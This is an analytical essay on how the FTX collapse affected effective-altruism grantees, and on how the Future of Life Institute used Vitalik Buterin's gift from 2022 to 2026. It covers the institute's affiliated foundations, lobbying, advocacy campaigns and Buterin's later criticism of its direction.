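Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse. It spent $753,162 on career transitions for individuals who had been counting on the Future Fund. This is small next to the fund's $132 million in four months, but it excludes support for organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately. For example, it gave ARC $1.25 million over two years, the same amount ARC was returning. The match may be a coincidence, though ARC had said other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

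The shortage affected people who had never dealt with FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives mostly small grants to people working on AI safety and other longtermist causes, raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available. By the fund's own ratings, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Some of the extra applicants had probably lost FTX funding, but applications had been growing quickly before the collapse too. By summer 2023, the fund had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its new standard.

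### Did grantees owe the money back?

ARC thought its grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It said returning the money was an easy decision because it had spent little of it, but a harder one for groups that had already spent theirs, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. ARC also said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back, but it returned the money in the same year that the estate promised full repayment.

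The Aceso Under Glass post makes a similar distinction for individuals. Its author wanted to give up the unspent part of the $33,000 and thought that others had a strong duty to do the same if they could without great hardship. The post does not count money already needed for salaries, taxes or moving costs as unspent.

One critic of Lightcone asked Habryka why he hadn't returned the money voluntarily, given that he had written several times about the harm effective altruism may have done in connection with FTX. He replied that by the time he learned of the fraud, the money was spent or committed under contracts, and Lightcone itself was in debt for much of 2023. He had tried to raise money specifically for FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund that, and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund barely covered Lightcone's existing bills.

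Habryka also thinks bankruptcy law treats nonprofits unfairly, and suggested extending the 1998 exception to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter pointed out that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the exception does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. A shorter time limit would not have helped either, since all of Lightcone's grants arrived within about seven months. It would also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its remaining money to causes they liked. The commenter also argued, on moral grounds, that a charity at least got some useful work out of the money, while the victims got nothing. This seems a good reason to return something, but a weaker reason to return the full amount when that could close an organisation that had acted in good faith and customers were on course to recover their dollar losses from other assets.

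### Should the movement's leaders have known?

People in effective altruism had helped to build Bankman-Fried's business. A reader of Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) quoted a since-deleted profile by the investment firm Sequoia. According to the profile, Jaan Tallinn supplied a good part of Alameda's first $50 million in loans, and Nishad Singh recalled that "everything was EA to start with". So the movement had unusually good access to people who knew Bankman-Fried well.

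Many of Alameda's early staff quit together in 2018, some of them on bad terms, and several described the split in comments below the Future Fund's resignation letter. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the firm, said they complained that Alameda took reckless risks and failed to keep investors' money separate from its own. A former employee disputed part of this account and saw "no elaborate conspiracy". Another, nbouscal, recalled that Alameda had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million from differences in bitcoin prices between Japan and other countries, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. Nbouscal told at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but suspected they took it as exaggeration.

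It's much less clear what the movement's leaders were told. Nbouscal had heard that former staff spoke to some of them, but had not been present. Habryka said almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. They also feared retaliation and asked him to keep their warnings confidential, which made them hard to pass on. Habryka thought the people promoting Bankman-Fried, many of them in Britain, were mostly not the ones who had given him these warnings. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that the split had been painful.

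Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found nothing to suggest that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, but acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. The finding is good evidence that its leaders were not accomplices. It does not address the former employees' complaint that leaders had heard about dishonesty and poor financial controls.

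Tyler Cowen, who had welcomed the fund's launch, observed that hardly anyone connected with it had seen the threat to its own existence, and he doubted their ability to predict existential risks in far more complex systems. One reader replied by asking how longtermists could have foreseen a Ponzi scheme. Professional investors with $1.7 billion at risk had missed it too. Failing to spot a fraudster is fairly weak evidence about anyone's estimate of AI risk, but it is stronger evidence about their ability to judge the people they work with, which the fund's regranting depended on.

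The philosopher Eric Schliesser blamed utilitarianism, which influenced Bankman-Fried and many effective altruists and holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Schliesser argued that utilitarians rarely count the risk that their own theory will do harm when people act on it, and that after a disaster they blame misguided followers. A commenter on the resignation letter argued more narrowly that Bankman-Fried seemed to think an altruist should take huge gambles because the worst outcome was to end up with nothing to give, but that a gamble with other people's money can leave the world worse off.

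Habryka had taken FTX's money while distrusting its founder. He thought it acceptable to take openly given money from people he considered immoral, and even preferable, because it left better funders with more to spend elsewhere. He also expected FTX's money to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims. But he chose another lender for a property purchase, because a long-term loan from FTX would have tied Lightcone more closely to it. Another commenter suggested that grantees who distrust a funder should say so publicly when they accept a grant, so that taking the money would not look like an endorsement, though someone else doubted that many people would dare to do this.

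Effective Ventures responded by checking its donors more rigorously, hiring more lawyers and turning its projects into independent organisations. With stricter checks, a charity might have asked for FTX's accounts or called former Alameda staff. Once the projects were independent, a claim against one would no longer threaten the others.

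## The Future of Life Institute after the gift, 2022 to 2026

Buterin stayed solvent, so nobody asked FLI to return the money. FLI's net assets still fell by 98% in 2022, from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. It had given much of the money to new nonprofits run by its own directors, and one of these has paid for most of FLI's work since.

### Where the $537 million went

Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* give the totals for 2022, which differ by $0.1 million here because of rounding.

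| 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | 537.1 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | −372.7 |
| Other spending | −6.3 |
| Investment losses | −150.8 |
| Net assets on 31 December | 11.6 |

According to ProPublica's summary of the tax return, $90.0 million of the investment loss came from sales and the other $60.8 million from assets that lost value without being sold. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so it had probably given away many of the unsold assets after their value fell.

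Neither document shows which assets lost value. US shares lost about 19% in 2022. Even if FLI had put all $413 million of its cash, savings and securities into a broad share fund in January, it would have lost only about $80 million, so it probably held something riskier. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies both did much worse that year, and FLI had started the year with $123.9 million of unexplained "other assets". The accounts don't show which of these caused the loss.

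The largest grant, $162.6 million, established the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the group in dispute with the FTX estate. Another $25.0 million established the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations. Kindora, a site that compiles grants from tax returns, dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' filings show they received the money in 2022. Cause IQ, a similar site, lists Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as the Future of Life Foundation's president.

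The Lightcone Foundation in effect holds FLI's savings. Its 2022 return, republished by Siviq, lists no employees and four directors, all of whom were also on FLI's board: Max Tegmark, Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. About $112.6 million of FLI's grant arrived as publicly traded securities. At the end of the year the foundation held $129.5 million in such securities, $11.6 million in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash.

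FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which gives it stability and protects its independence. Tax law probably explains why it needed other charities to hold the money. A US charity that gets nearly all its money from one person risks becoming a "private foundation", which pays tax on its investment income and in practice cannot lobby. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation both avoid this by filing as "supporting organisations" of the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI itself created.

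### What outsiders can no longer see

The Lightcone Foundation made one grant in 2022, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. The donor's tax return shows only the grant to that charity. The charity publishes a list of its own grants, but it runs accounts for many donors and does not have to show which account paid for which grant. Outsiders therefore can't trace where the $10 million goes unless someone volunteers the information. Federal law also sets no deadline for spending the money.

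FLI had already given the same charity $10 million in 2021, and the Lightcone Foundation later added $10.75 million. The returns describe all of these grants only as support for the donor's or the Future of Life Foundation's mission. By contrast, FLI's 2024 return lists $2.5 million to the Silicon Valley charity and names the projects it was for, including Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

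Roughly $180 million of the $372.7 million that FLI granted in 2022 has no named recipient. The Lightcone and Future of Life foundations received about half of the total, and the other grants on Kindora's list that could date from that year come to less than $10 million. Given the group's habits, a donor-advised fund is a plausible destination for the rest, but that is a guess.

The arrangement also makes FLI's yearly accounts misleading when read alone. The table combines figures from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 with its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

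| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Lightcone Foundation | 4.25 | 21.05 | 45.20 |
| From all other donors | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Grants | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

FLI ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, less than five weeks' spending at that year's rate, but it was in no danger of running out of money. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* profile puts that foundation's assets at $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. The foundation held more than it had two years earlier, despite making about $46 million in grants in between. FLI had sent it another $6.5 million, and investment gains probably account for much of the rest.

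### What the gift paid for

Nearly all the money FLI has spent since 2021 came from Buterin's tokens or the returns on them. From 2022 to 2025, FLI spent $86 million, not counting the 2022 grants, and received about $770,000 from other donors. The gift therefore allowed FLI to grow from four employees in 2021 to 29 in 2024.

The gift's effect is clearest on work that needed only money. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants programme funded by Buterin, including fellowships in his name for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers working on AI safety. The programme alone would have used up everything he had expected the tokens to fetch, even at his highest estimate. FLI also paid for a five-year director's post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a summary published by FLI, the centre says it could not have recruited a director without this support. Grantees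 tend to be generous in crediting their funders, but the claim is plausible because few small research centres can promise a salary for five years on their own.

Much of the money went to other causes. The Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded to help people compare news coverage, received about $16.3 million in total from FLI and the Lightcone Foundation, as much as FLI spent on everything in 2023. In 2024 FLI gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risk. It also gave $619,861 for research on the consequences of nuclear war and $169,000 for conserving biodiversity.

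FLI's best-known act came in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The gift probably mattered less here. FLI had organised prominent open letters in 2015 and 2018 on a tiny budget, and it spent less than $1 million on marketing and communications in 2023. The letter would have made news without Buterin's money, because GPT-4 was so new and the signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The money instead paid for a staff that could spend the following months talking to legislators.

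The same caution applies to the European Union's AI Act. FLI pressed for the law to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and in 2021 it gave $120,000 to The Future Society, another nonprofit, for advocacy on the act. The final law covered these systems, but ChatGPT had become hugely popular while legislators were still negotiating, and leaving it out would have been hard to defend.

Money probably mattered more in the later campaigns, which were aimed at the general public. FLI's marketing budget tripled in 2025. In October of that year it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In March 2026 it organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which had more than a million signatures by September.

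### How much influence the money buys

Politico drew attention to the size of the gift in March 2024, and FLI replied that industry spends far more. FLI is surely right about lobbying in the narrow sense. Its 2024 return, also republished by Siviq, shows that its lobbying costs rose from $89,004 in 2021 to $401,201 in 2024, about 2% of its spending that year. The legal limit for a charity of its size was $1 million.

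US tax law counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so most policy research and publicity falls outside FLI's reported lobbying total. In 2024 FLI paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", more than all the lobbying it reported that year, so FLI must have classified some of the firm's work as something else. In Europe that year FLI recorded $1.57 million of policy work and only $36,665 of lobbying. It also paid a single communications firm $1.1 million.

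FLI has a small lobbying budget, but it claims in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) to have "helped shape important legislation" in Europe and the US. If so, its critics have a reasonable interest in who funds it, even if Google or Meta could easily outspend it.

Some critics objected more to FLI's priorities than to its budget. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher and co-author of a paper the pause letter had cited, said that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited FLI's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and some people, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, signed it for those reasons. Mitchell's objection is stronger when applied to funding, because the people studying the harms she had in mind received no comparable windfall. A donor's interests therefore helped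 determine which warnings were heard.

### Is FLI independent?

FLI says that the gift came without conditions, that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and that it takes no money from governments, big technology companies or anyone trying to build AGI. Its finances page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies whose money FLI would refuse.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can refuse Anthropic's money and still have a director with a financial interest in the company. Jaan Tallinn, who has donated to FLI and sits on its board, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. An earlier version of FLI's finances page said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version, which is more reassuring but describes the same facts, says that he shares in decisions like the other four directors and is bound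 by the same rules on conflicts of interest.

That interest has not visibly softened FLI's views. FLI has campaigned for a pause on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, either of which would hurt Anthropic's investors. A subtler bias, such as criticising one company less than its rivals, would be much harder for an outsider to detect.

Because FLI doesn't depend on many donors, it also answers to few people. Two of its five directors are independent, according to its 2024 return, and four of the five were on the Lightcone Foundation's first board. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees. Independent directors set executive pay, according to the 2024 return, and auditors approved the 2025 accounts. Still, FLI mainly has to persuade a foundation run by its own directors that its work is worthwhile, while a charity that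 depends on many donors has to keep persuading those donors.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark said that FLI learned of the paper's views during its checks, some months after making the offer, and immediately withdrew it.

### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026 Buterin said publicly that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI. According to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a summary on the news page of the crypto exchange BingX, he complained that FLI had moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI.

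FLI's accounts partly support his claim. Marketing and communications grew from 6% of its spending in 2023 to 13% in 2025, and the amount spent on them rose sixfold. Grants still made up more than half of the total in 2025, although some grants also pay for advocacy. The wider agenda had shrunk but not disappeared. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes an open letter against nuclear escalation that seven Nobel laureates signed, and FLI was still funding research on nuclear war two years later.

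Buterin's second complaint was about policies that rely on safeguards built into AI models and tools for making biological material. He thought these safeguards were too fragile. A company can train its model to refuse to help design a virus, for example, and a manufacturer can program a DNA synthesiser to reject dangerous sequences. But anyone with their own copy of a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and someone who controls the synthesiser may be able to change its software.

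He also feared that such policies might lead to a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would be the obvious next step if safeguards failed once people had their own copies. Governments would probably exempt their own security agencies, so ordinary users would lose access to powerful AI while some of the institutions most able to abuse it kept theirs.

This is a serious worry, but each step could fail to happen. A safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop someone less skilled, and a law could restrict only the most dangerous models. FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence does not depend on safeguards inside models, because it would stop companies from building superintelligence at all. The point about security agencies applies more to the ban, since exempting them would leave governments free to build superintelligence.

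Whoever is right, Buterin could do little except argue. He had given up control of the money in 2021, and FLI's directors had been deciding how to use it for nearly five years when he objected. His criticism is the best evidence for FLI's claim that its largest donor does not control it. It also shows that a donor who makes an unconditional gift loses control over how the money is used, which matters more when the gift turns out to be worth far more than he expected.

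### Who funds the field now

Coefficient Giving, which funded the field before either crypto fortune did, remained its main funder. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of groups that campaign on AI risk, estimated that it had supplied about 71% of the $2.9 billion in funding she had mapped. That is roughly $2.1 billion, or about four times what FLI got for its tokens.

The estimate includes projected spending and may count grants that pass through several organisations more than once. For example, some of the money FLI gave the Lightcone Foundation in 2022 later returned to FLI and then went to other charities, so the same dollar could appear as three grants. But Coefficient's share would fall to half only if about $1.2 billion of its total were duplicates or projected money that never arrives.
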